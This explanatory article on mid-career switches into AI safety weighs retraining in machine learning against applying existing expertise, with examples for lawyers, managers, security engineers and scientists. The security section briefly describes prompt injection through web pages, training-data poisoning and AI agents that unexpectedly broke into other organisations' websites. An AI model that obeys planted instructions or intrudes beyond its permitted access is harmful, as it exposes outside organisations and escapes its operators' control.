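# Switching into AI safety mid-career: retraining in machine learning or using existing expertise

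## What the choice is and who faces it

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. People in the field worry that humans could lose control of such systems, that criminals or governments could use them to make weapons, and that whoever owns the strongest ones could gain unchecked power. People who want to help after ten or twenty years in another profession must decide whether to retrain in machine learning or use the expertise they already have.

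Take a 42-year-old commercial lawyer who has worked on technology contracts and data protection for fifteen years. She could stop practising, learn to program and train neural networks, and after a year or two apply for junior research posts in machine learning. (Machine learning is the method behind current AI, in which a system picks up patterns from data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer.) Or she could read about the field in the evenings for a couple of months, then apply to a think tank that drafts AI legislation or an AI company that needs advice on its legal duties.

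Someone moving into AI safety mid-career can retrain from scratch or apply their existing expertise. Retraining from scratch means spending months or years learning a new occupation, usually machine learning research, in which earlier experience counts for little. Applying existing expertise means taking safety work that uses the skills of their present profession, such as a job at a think tank, and learning only what the new field requires.

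Real cases rarely fit neatly into either retraining or using existing expertise. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes herself as a freelance web designer and developer who has made moving into AI safety her priority since late 2025, when she was also worried about what AI was doing to her own trade. Davidson (2026) comes from business experimentation, on a team that supported more than 500 experiments at a time and where a small fault could cost millions of dollars. By August 2026 Davidson was adding technical study to that long experience, taking a course from BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, and studying alone, with projects to follow.

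### The work and the employers

Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, study the calculations inside the models to explain their behavior, and design training methods and safeguards. A research lead chooses research questions and directs others in answering them. A research contributor, often a research engineer, builds and runs experiments within the direction a lead has set. Someone who has just learned machine learning would normally start as a contributor, because judging which questions are worth answering takes research practice that a course can hardly provide.

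Security specialists protect AI models from theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Policy staff and lawyers draft and interpret rules for AI developers, brief legislators, write technical standards and check whether companies comply.

Like any organisation, those in AI safety also need people to handle hiring, budgets, contracts and events, and to manage research teams and training programmes. Communications staff write newsletters, make videos and talk to journalists. In this field, a generalist is someone who works in operations, management, communications or programmes rather than in research or policy. The term can mislead outsiders because it includes a finance director with twenty years of specialist practice but not a lawyer who drafts legislation.

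The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ people in all these lines of work. So do governments, at bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, and the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for them. Nonprofits, think tanks and university groups do much of the independent research, and philanthropic foundations fund a good part of it. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer from a nonprofit that gives career advice, mentions hundreds of jobs at such organisations, most of them non-technical. It also lists things people can do without joining one, such as journalism, academic research or founding a new project.

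People in the field disagree about whether to work for a leading AI company. 80,000 Hours reports that some would avoid these companies altogether because they build the technology that creates the danger. Others want people who care about the risks inside even the most reckless companies, or would rather strengthen whichever company behaves best. The lawyer will have to decide early, because ruling these companies out removes some of the largest employers from an already short list.

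### How many people do this work

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety range from a few hundred to several thousand, largely because they cover different groups of people. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put the number at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. About three quarters of these people did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

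A later count, from 2025, found 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours cites this figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* but considers it probably too low, because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It would miss a professor who studies how to make AI models reliable in a computer science department that has never used the label. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), however their employers describe themselves. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though forecasters' definitions differ. The organisation's primer also gives a figure of a few thousand for people working full time, and a looser upper limit of under 10,000.

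Olson (2026) gives a much smaller figure in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, an opinion column for Bloomberg. Olson looked at how the AI companies staff their safety work and judged that the people doing it might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. This rough estimate covers only AI companies, so it is compatible with a total of several thousand.

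The best recent estimate for the whole field is a few thousand people, of whom about 1,100 work at organisations labelled as AI safety. The larger number is a judgement by 80,000 Hours, which shows no tally, and the smaller one depends on which organisations were listed. The difference between the estimates of 400 and 1,100 can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Hilton's interval already reached 1,000 in 2023.

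The field is small on any of these figures. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. 80,000 Hours infers from comparisons like this that each additional person can make a bigger difference in AI safety than in causes with more staff. But a field of a few thousand people will not have many vacancies in any one month for a specialist in data protection, however good she is.

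### From no preparation to a doctorate

Retraining and using existing expertise differ by degree, because a career changer can spend any amount of time preparing. An accountant or a security engineer may find an employer who needs their current skills and apply without preparation.

Most people need to do at least some reading. For those who already have work experience, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, perhaps doing a short project, and then applying for jobs. At ten hours a week, that takes between two weeks and five months. The main benefit is familiarity with the risks, organisations, debates and priorities of AI safety, which employers look for even in staff who do no research. People disagree about how much of this context is enough. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post that urges the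 field to recruit mid-career professionals, argues that about a week's reading and a weekend workshop would be reasonably adequate. One commenter was "pretty skeptical", but allowed that someone in operations might need only the basics at first and could learn the rest over time.

If applications fail, 80,000 Hours advises asking people in the field how best to spend the next 3 to 12 months. They may suggest a series of independent projects or a fellowship, which in this field means a selective, usually paid programme of supervised safety work lasting weeks or months. Many fellowships take people near the start of their careers, but some are now for experienced professionals. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list on a personal website of programmes that accept outsiders, includes a paid residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical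 leaders, a paid fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Most of the programmes on the list require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. However, they run on yearly or half-yearly cycles with short application windows, so missing a deadline can mean a six-month wait.

A master's degree in machine learning usually takes one or two years. 80,000 Hours treats it as a detour that is sometimes worth making for career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make later work more effective. It suggests that people who are starting a career or need to reskill spend one to three years building a skill. A doctorate takes three to six years, depending on the country, and is the traditional training for a research lead. Some people who already work in AI now hesitate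 to start one. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents collaborate at a software company, told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that she was questioning her plans for a PhD. Hesitating makes sense for anyone with short timelines, meaning they expect AGI or a comparable level of AI to arrive soon.

The length of a course is a poor guide to how long a switch takes. Ramp-up is the time between starting to prepare and doing useful work, and it is separate from the wait for a job offer. The lawyer might know enough to be useful after 80 hours of reading and then spend nine months applying. A graduate of a master's programme might have an offer before her final exam and still need months on the job before her experiments are much use to anyone else.

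The subject of a course also doesn't determine which kind of switch a person is making. Suppose the lawyer spends three months learning how researchers test models for dangerous abilities, so that she can write a better law on testing. She has studied something technical, but an employer would still hire her as a lawyer. If she had spent those months preparing to run the tests herself, her fifteen years in practice would have counted for little in the application.

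### What is different about a late switch

A graduate of 23 has almost no professional record to lose, but at 42 that record is the largest asset a person brings, and she can either use it or leave it behind. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* emphasises that employers can judge people by such records, so organisations could seek out the people they want instead of waiting for applications. This works only to the extent that the old work resembles the new. Fifteen years of drafting good contracts is evidence that someone can draft a regulation, but very weak evidence that she can debug a training run.

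She also has fewer working years left in which to use what she learns. If she retires at 67, two years of study take 8% of her remaining working time, compared with less than 5% for someone aged 24. Based on considerations like these, 80,000 Hours advises, as a rule of thumb, that people under 24 should typically concentrate on building career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they have, while those between 25 and 30 could go either way. It offers no data on how people of different ages fared, and it says that much depends on the opportunities a person has.

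Money also matters more mid-career. Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that he had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with the AI safety nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay. A single person with low rent can live on that, but someone just as worried about AI who has a mortgage and two children may not be able to. People who take a self-funded career break to study or apply for jobs have no income and live on their savings. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls it a bit unreasonable to expect established people to quit their jobs, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme with no guarantee of a stable job afterwards. A commenter replied that the hardship might usefully select for commitment, but then partly withdrew the point because family obligations can stop even committed people.

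### Where the disagreement lies

Advisers who send the lawyer to a machine learning course and advisers who tell her to apply for jobs right away may agree about everything so far, but they disagree about what employers lack. If organisations turn away experienced applicants for lack of technical skill, study is the remedy, but a machine learning degree is a slow way to acquire context if that is what applicants are missing. The advisers also disagree about how long it takes to become productive in each role, and about what to conclude from people who have already tried to switch, since those who got jobs are easier to find than those who gave up and returned to their old profession.

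Other disagreements concern risk and time. A year without salary is riskier for a lawyer who can't return to her firm afterwards. A two-year course makes much more sense to someone who expects AGI in twenty years than to someone who expects it in three. AI systems may take over the work of a junior research engineer before she has finished learning it, though they may also take over much of a lawyer's drafting.

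The evidence on most of these points consists of personal accounts, small surveys and the judgement of advisers, some of whom work for organisations that exist to bring people into the field.

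## The case for retraining as a machine learning researcher

People who recommend retraining usually believe that the worst outcomes from AI would come from a technical failure, and that too few people can prevent one. They also think that someone with an unusual gift for research may achieve far more by moving into it, even late, and that the training will still help if she later goes into policy, management or grantmaking. Some people give up little by retraining, because AI safety needs almost nothing from their current profession.

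### A technical problem with few people on it

*AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, makes the first argument most fully. It argues that the gravest risk is misalignment, in which AI systems aim at things people don't want and carry out plans that reduce humanity's influence over the future. Even if a law requires developers to prevent this, someone still has to find out how. The method must also leave the systems useful enough for companies to adopt it, and must keep working as they grow more capable. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were doing this technical work in 2022, and thinks it may be the career in which people suited to it can do the most good.

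The review admits that solutions may be very hard to find, and that researchers disagree so strongly that a newcomer will meet people who consider her work useless. How hard the technical problem is also depends partly on policy. Daniel Ziegler, then an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that better international coordination would give researchers more time and keep them from having to race. A lawyer who helps bring about that coordination makes the technical problem easier without doing any machine learning.

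A shortage of researchers is a reason to train more of them only if organisations can take them on. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that many talented juniors were entering the field, but that organisations had too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money to hire. Someone who has just retrained needs supervision too, so at first they take up senior researchers' time, which is what the field is shortest of. The argument from neglect is therefore a much stronger case for more research leads than for more beginners.

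### Who could do the work

Most technical safety jobs are empirical and involve running experiments on existing models and writing a lot of code. 80,000 Hours thinks strong software engineers can apply for contributor roles in this work right away, even without a background in machine learning, though one helps. It reports two employers' rough tests of "strong". Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer candidate who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests date from when people wrote such code by hand, so passing one today with an AI agent's help is weaker evidence of a candidate's ability.

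Those who want to lead research usually need a doctorate, mainly for the practice it gives in setting and carrying out a research agenda. Getting into a top-20 programme in machine learning probably requires a workshop paper as first author and a major conference paper as third author, which may mean working as a research assistant for a year or two before applying. Research contributors can also become leads without a doctorate, and at some large companies the two jobs are becoming less distinct.

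Theoretical researchers prove theorems and reason about systems that don't exist yet. This work suits people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science, roughly those who could have got into one of the ten best doctoral programmes. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does this work, was open to people with no research experience. It looked for creativity, broad mathematical knowledge, practice in designing algorithms or proving theorems, and a lot of prior thought about alignment. Theoretical posts are rarer than empirical ones.

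80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It also warns that the jobs are very hard to get and that preparing for them can take several years. It doesn't say how common the fast cases are.

### Ziegler and Olsson

Ziegler's is one of two fast cases that became well known. He studied computer science at MIT and did research there on formal verification, mathematically proving that a program does what it should. Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning although he had almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would matter, and an online analysis of his genes had wrongly indicated a heart condition.

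In January 2018 he asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what he should study. He and a housemate spent six weeks reading papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They also programmed the main algorithms and got them working, and OpenAI hired him.

Catherine Olsson had spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience and found the work solitary and slow. In spring 2016 she asked Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI whom she knew slightly from MIT, whether he had any jobs. She did a trial project in her afternoons and evenings, then moved to San Francisco and became a software engineer at OpenAI. She later went to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

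Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), to accompany Wiblin and Harris's interview with her and Ziegler. The guide used Ziegler's six weeks as its case study. Asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, Olsson said "most". A year later, *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) offered its own steps, which Ziegler had looked over, and referred readers to the interview. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than when she wrote it.

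Ziegler's later career supports the optimists, because he prepared for six weeks and went on to become a research lead. According to his staff biography at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, he spent three years at OpenAI and two at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, then led METR's research on AI agents. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as first author of a 2019 paper on training language models from human preferences. At OpenAI he also helped build GPT-3, a language model far more capable than its predecessors, and some people in the field think that kind of work adds to the danger from AI.

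Ziegler and Olsson are odd models for a 42-year-old to follow. Both had computer science degrees from MIT and came straight from graduate school. Ziegler called himself privileged to be able to spend a couple of months trying. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that luck had played a huge part, because she happened to leave her doctorate just when OpenAI needed people like her. A later guide, *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting.

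Hiring has changed too. Ziegler was the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, which had about six people in 2018, and he thought he got the job mostly by doing well in the interview. The people MATS Research interviewed now care most about having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, more than about credentials, interviews or even publications. The leading AI companies also rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety methods into products.

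Junior openings are scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026, excluding the leading AI companies. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The count misses unadvertised jobs, and eight organisations are a small sample. Still, someone who repeated Ziegler's six weeks today would have code to show but nobody to vouch for her. MATS Research points out that a fellowship can supply the reference, though MATS has an interest in saying so.

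### How much a better fit is worth

With odds like these, retraining makes sense only if the reward for succeeding is large. The argument that it can be rests on how unequal people's output is. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) summarises an informal review of the research. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of all output. In heavy-tailed fields, where a few people produce much of the total, the top 10% produce between a third and nearly all of it. Scientific citations follow this heavy-tailed pattern.

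One cause is that complex work multiplies small advantages. Suppose an experiment has ten steps and succeeds only if all of them go right. A researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 35% of her experiments, and one who manages 95% will succeed in 60%. 80,000 Hours concludes that in research it could be worth changing paths for a small gain in relative fit. It suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times.

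That depends on how heavy the tail is. Output that results from many factors multiplied together tends to follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has standard deviation σ, a person at the 95th percentile produces e^(0.8σ) times as much as one at the 80th. With σ = 1, this is 2.2 times as much, and the top 1% of people produce over 9% of the total. With σ = 0.32, it is 1.3 times as much, and the top 1% produce 2.2%. For the person at the 95th percentile to produce three times as much as the one at the 80th, the top 10% would have to produce more than half the total. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the forum post in which Max Daniel and Ben Todd presented the full review, used simulations to argue that multiplying abilities together needn't produce a heavy tail.

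80,000 Hours has no figures for AI safety research, and citations may exaggerate the differences between scientists because, as another commenter pointed out, researchers all cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. Luck also produces unequal results, and nobody can plan a career around it, so what matters is how well a person can predict her own output in a new field. The best evidence that output is predictable is that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and that scientists' early work predicts their lifetime output even after allowing for luck. A lawyer of 42 has no early work in machine learning to go by, but she can get some idea of her likely output by spending a few days trying to replicate a paper, as Ziegler recommends.

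The premise that a few people do a large share of the work in a demanding field is also a reason for those people to stay where they are. Suppose a security engineer at the 98th percentile of her profession would reach the 80th in machine learning research. If σ = 1 in both fields, she would go from nearly eight times the median output to a little over twice the median. She would contribute more by retraining only if a typical researcher did more than three times as much for AI safety as a typical security engineer. Her percentile in machine learning is also only a guess, while her ranking in security is based on fifteen years of evidence.

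This reply works only where safety organisations need what the person excels at. A leading particle physicist does nothing for AI safety by staying in particle physics, so the fair comparison is between the safety jobs she could get. Someone who is good at a job in which performance varies little loses little by leaving it. But for the security engineer, or a lawyer with a strong record in technology regulation, the heavy-tail argument favours staying in her profession unless she has real evidence of a talent for research.

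### What the training is worth later

A person who retrains may not stay in research. 80,000 Hours notes that technical people can often move into governance, where their training and industry experience are useful and uncommon. Olsson said in 2018 that people who were both technically competent and good managers were hard to find. She soon took a different route herself, leaving engineering for the foundation Open Philanthropy, where *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019) lists her as a senior programme associate for AI risk. Experience debugging experiments would plausibly help someone decide which ones to fund.

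Employers seem to ask for this background less often than the argument implies. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board. Leadership posts mostly called for management skills together with operations, strategy or policy skills, and research and technical skills were not very important. A director who understands the research may still make better decisions, even if the advertisement didn't ask for that knowledge. In policy, the people MATS Research interviewed complained that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, or even which agencies exist, and that much of this can only be learned by working there. This evidence is weaker because MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about research, but it suggests that a civil servant who wants to work on AI policy would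 do better to add a short technical course to her experience than to leave for a research career.

### Careers with little to transfer

An orthodontist can't work on AI safety as an orthodontist. If she has to learn a new occupation anyway, her years of practice are not a reason to choose or avoid machine learning. She might have run a clinic with twelve staff, which would be relevant experience for a job in operations. Marais, the web designer, chose to become a generalist.

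Many such people also lack the quantitative background, in computing or another field, that 80,000 Hours says technical safety research calls for. Someone who last studied calculus at school would give up the least by retraining, but she would have the most to learn and would then be competing for the few junior posts.

### Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers

The case for retraining is strongest for people whose previous work used many of the same skills, and software engineers are the clearest example. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that Tom Brown, one of the most successful research engineers she knew, had previously built web start-ups. Start-up work had taught him to try things quickly, which she thought mattered more for research code than exhaustive testing. Engineering experience may matter even more now that AI agents write much of the code. According to MATS Research,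 senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad design, while juniors often accept code that someone must later rewrite.

Physicists and mathematicians already have the quantitative training. Ziegler said he used a small part of it in his daily work, mainly basic probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to take gradients, which measure how a model's error changes as its parameters change. A physicist with a doctorate has also practised running her own research, which is the main thing a second doctorate would teach her. A mathematician can aim for theoretical work, which requires relatively little engineering, if she accepts that there are few jobs.

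These people are only partly starting from scratch, because much of their earlier experience is still useful. A physicist who has spent ten years fitting models to noisy detector data must learn the software and find out which questions about language models are still open, but she already knows how to design an experiment and how to tell when a result is an artefact. She does lose seniority. Her judgement about which physics problems are worth a year's work won't fully carry over, and she will probably start as a contributor under a research lead younger than she is.

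## The case for using the skills one already has

Someone who takes safety work in their own profession can keep most of the seniority that a retrained physicist gives up. People who recommend this path also think it often does more good. They argue from comparative advantage, the idea in economics that people should divide up work according to what each gives up to do it. A person may therefore be most useful in a job that a colleague could do better, if the colleague has more valuable work to do.

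### A manager and four researchers

Suppose four safety researchers could each complete four experiments a year if they did nothing else. They have no manager, so each spends a quarter of her time on hiring, budgets and planning, and together they complete 12 experiments. An experienced manager wants to join them. If she retrains as a researcher, she will complete two experiments a year, bringing the total to 14. If she takes over all the administration, the researchers get that time back and the total rises to 16.

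Administration could be the better choice even if she were worse at it than the four researchers, who together spend one full working year on it. If she could do only three quarters of that work in a year, they would gain enough time for three more experiments, for a total of 15. She would be three quarters as productive as they are in administration but only half as productive in research, so her comparative advantage would be in administration. Retraining would be the better choice only if she could take over less than half of the researchers' administrative work.

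The example assumes that the researchers would otherwise do this work themselves. If another manager who was nearly as good would have taken the job, she adds only the difference between the two. In AI safety there is often no such person. Aaron Gertler, who posted a career review for 80,000 Hours on recruiting and training people for the field, reports that experienced staff sometimes have to manage others even though it isn't their comparative advantage. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship.

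Gertler also tries to estimate how much one person can multiply the work of others. BlueDot, a training organisation, has seven staff, and nearly 1,000 of its former students now have full-time AI safety jobs. Gertler calculates that if its courses raised each of these students' chances of joining the field by only about 10%, its staff would in effect be directly responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 each. The 10% is an assumption, and some of those students took jobs that other good applicants would have filled. A finance director at a small think tank would also multiply others' work far less than someone whose courses reach thousands of people.

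### How much to learn before applying

80,000 Hours' recommendation of 20 to 200 hours of preparation comes from a primer by its co-founder, Benjamin Todd. He tells people who still can't find a job to work out the minimum additional skills, connections and credentials they need, and get only those. Todd thinks this is often enough because few people know much about the most powerful forms of AI, so a newcomer has less to catch up on than in an older field.

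In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested asking people at an organisation one hopes to join what to do in the next three months to be in the best position to get the job. A think tank might tell the lawyer to write a paper on how a law should define a safety incident. She could do that in her evenings, and it would show the think tank how she works. A general course in machine learning would take longer and might not address the employer's doubts.

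Todd advises people over 30 to rely on their existing skills because they have less to gain from further preparation than people under 24. He guesses that a new graduate who spends ten years rising through government might become 10 or 100 times as able to help, whereas a mid-career lawyer has already made most of that progress. He advises people who get offers to weigh the organisation's mission, the team's quality, the role's influence and their own fit, and to reassess after a year or two. He also warns that many of these jobs are very competitive.

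*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* proposes cutting the preparation to a week's reading and a weekend workshop. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers directly invited the best competitive debaters of the past decade. The debaters did some reading and spent two days in talks and discussions, and the organisers are now helping those who are interested to apply for jobs. The post suggests doing the same for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals, then offering grants to those who decide to move. The workshops would cover many kinds of risk and leave out the field's internal disputes, which participants could study later.

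The commenter who doubted that a week was enough and wanted to keep some friction as a test of commitment argued that organisers can't tell before a workshop who is committed. The commenter also thought that people can pick up a shallow version of an unfamiliar outlook on their own but usually need help to understand it properly. Brilliant debaters might then talk the field into the wrong strategy.

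The post gives no figures on how many of the debaters have found safety jobs, so this remains one person's judgement against another's. The right amount of preparation probably depends on how much discretion the job involves. A director who misunderstands the debate about AI risk may spend the budget on the wrong projects, while an accountant with the same misunderstanding can still produce correct accounts. A few months of evening reading would also test commitment, and a parent with a mortgage could do it without giving up a salary.

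### Lawyers

A commercial lawyer can read a long statute, find the ambiguities and tell a client what it requires. Radzaj (2026), in *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, adds that lawyers know how to test evidence and prepare for an opponent who will attack every weak point. Radzaj is a barrister with more than a decade in litigation and human rights. He thinks lawyers could work on liability and insurance rules that change how AI companies behave, or help researchers design tests of AI models that give lawmakers usable evidence. At first he struggled with the amount of information and with telling what mattered from what didn't. Reading and conversation are a better remedy for that lack of context than learning to program.

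New laws are starting to create jobs for such people, most clearly the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can demand information from the companies that build the most capable models, order them to correct problems and fine them. It employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 more posts for 2027, all devoted to enforcing the Act. They are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

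A legal officer needs a master's degree in law and two years' experience in EU digital legislation, competition law or product safety law, or a bachelor's degree and three years. The experience must include hands-on compliance work, such as audits or investigations, for a regulator or a company it regulates. Applicants must also know the AI Act and the legal problems AI raises, and the Commission counts knowledge of data protection law as an advantage. If the 42-year-old lawyer is an EU citizen who speaks two of its languages and has done such compliance work, she could prepare by studying just the AI Act.

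She might still hesitate. Recruitment depends on the 2027 budget, and the call closed on 8 September 2026. In a separate notice for one legal officer, the European Commission (2026) offered a one-year contract, renewable for up to six years in total, with a nine-month probation. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's trouble in building its team partly to low pay and slow procedures. These terms would suit a lawyer on secondment or between jobs better than a partner in a firm.

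New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), these large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

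New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and is looking for lawyers to staff it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will also deal with digital scams, data privacy and chatbots, so only part of its work will concern the most serious risks. Companies will need legal help too, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to have lawyers work on the safety framework alongside engineers and security staff. But few companies train models of this size, and they may give the work to lawyers they already employ.

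Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Illinois law adds independent audits of whether companies comply. These audits will require judgments about what counts as proof that a company followed its own safety framework, and compliance lawyers have settled that kind of question many times. But the audits haven't started, so the jobs are still a forecast, and the law has yet to show any effect on hiring. By comparison, the AI Act has produced dozens of posts so far, and New York has opened recruitment for one unit.

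### Operations and research managers

Managers can move into AI safety with less change to their daily work than most people. A career review by 80,000 Hours describes several senior posts in the field that are hard to fill. A chief operating officer turns an organisation's decisions into working systems for hiring, pay and internal management. A chief of staff takes work off a chief executive, for example by running a hiring round or drafting public statements. Programme managers design and run workshops and fellowships, while research managers plan projects, set goals and help researchers who get stuck.

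This experience is more valuable when an organisation is growing. The review mentions one safety nonprofit that plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. A founder who has never managed more than ten people might learn to run an organisation that size by trial and error, but someone who has seen a company double would know which procedures fail first.

Managers mostly need to learn context, and many employers reject experienced applicants who lack it, because ordinary management decisions in this field depend on beliefs about AI. Someone who expects AI to completely change the organisation's work within two years would plan a three-year budget differently. A recruiter has to recognise when an otherwise impressive candidate doesn't share the organisation's aims. Employers may also expect applicants to say how likely they think something is and what would change their minds,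 which is unusual in most companies.

How much of this knowledge people need depends on the job. Those who build payroll or IT systems need less, and research managers need to understand the projects they oversee, but not as deeply as the researchers do. For strategic roles, this knowledge can matter more than seniority. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several years less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Some organisations therefore train and promote junior staff instead of hiring from outside. A manager with twenty years' experience may be competing with a 28-year-old who has spent three years in the field, and a few months of serious reading could improve the manager's chances more than another management qualification.

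### Security engineers

A security engineer already knows how to control access to valuable files, detect intruders and find weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. In its call for AI Office staff, the European Commission seeks specialists who can protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and who can audit security or assess how much AI helps attackers. New York's law will increase companies' demand for such people, because large developers must publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

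Some of the problems will be new to her. A company has to keep its model weights secret while copying them onto many machines to serve customers and letting its own researchers experiment with them. Attackers can also work through the model, by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read or by planting misleading examples in training data. And the intruder may be a model that the company is running. Legal 500 reports that a few US states have taken or are considering legal action over AI agents that unexpectedly broke into other organisations' websites.

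She can learn all this while working in security, and the M3 fellowship could shorten the process. She would not need to become a machine learning researcher. At a leading AI company, though, she would be protecting trade secrets as well as the public, so anyone who objects to working for these companies would object to this job too.

### Biologists and other scientists

A virologist knows which steps in growing a dangerous virus most beginners fail at. That helps her judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker or only repeat what is in a textbook. An engineer without her training would struggle to do this. The AI Office's call for specialists includes people who understand AI and also know about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

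She would have to learn how to test a model. A model may refuse a question in one wording and answer it in another, so a single refusal proves little. To show that the model adds to the danger, she would also have to compare its answers with what a person could find through a search engine. An engineer could write the software and run the tests, and she could choose the questions and mark the answers.

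Jobs in pandemic prevention may suit other people better. Todd says this work mainly needs people who can build companies and engineer things. A biologist who has developed and manufactured a product would therefore have an advantage over one who has only done basic research.

Some scientists may be able to contribute without changing jobs. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 of the state's scientists will help a new centre at Binghamton University test advanced AI systems. A possible weakness, according to Engadget, is that the centre can study only what companies make public.

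Skills from other sciences transfer unevenly. The AI Office wants economists, forecasters, and social scientists who can design experiments and surveys, so a psychologist who studies persuasion could apply without leaving her subject. A geologist would have to change subjects, though experience running a laboratory might help her get a job as a research manager.

### Staying in one's post

People who can't move, or whom nobody hires, can still help from where they are. Todd suggests giving money, explaining the risks to others, supporting political action and preparing to switch when a suitable job opens up. As an example of what money could do, he says the testing nonprofit METR had ideas for about 30 excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. It has to compete for staff with companies that pay huge salaries, and it needs computing power for its experiments.

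Todd still thinks that people who can change careers do more good that way than by donating, and the amount of money available is a reason to agree. 80,000 Hours reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on these problems in the coming years. Compared with sums that large, $20,000 a year from a lawyer's salary will matter only where large funders can't or won't give. Those funders can't quickly produce another lawyer with fifteen years' practice.

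Her present job may already give her some influence. *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, a post by the head of legal at the AI evaluations company EquiStamp, argues that lawyers who learn about AI safety nearly always go into policy, leaving too few to make companies comply once a law has passed. Many firms give that task to their privacy staff. In a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which the post cites, more than half of the respondents designing rules for their organisation's use of AI were building them on an existing privacy programme. AI may therefore already be part of a data protection lawyer's job.

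A lawyer at a bank may have limited influence. She can make the bank more careful about the AI it buys, but she has little say in how anyone trains it. The EU's privacy law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and is supposed to guarantee that person's independence. When 25 regulators analysed more than 17,000 responses about how this worked in practice in 2023, they found that some officers had too few resources, too little expertise or no direct line to senior management. One commenter, who writes as a data protection officer, said that such officers can only advise and persuade. Another pointed out that if very powerful AI is close, what happens inside a few AI companies will matter much more than how other firms comply.

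### The pull of familiar work

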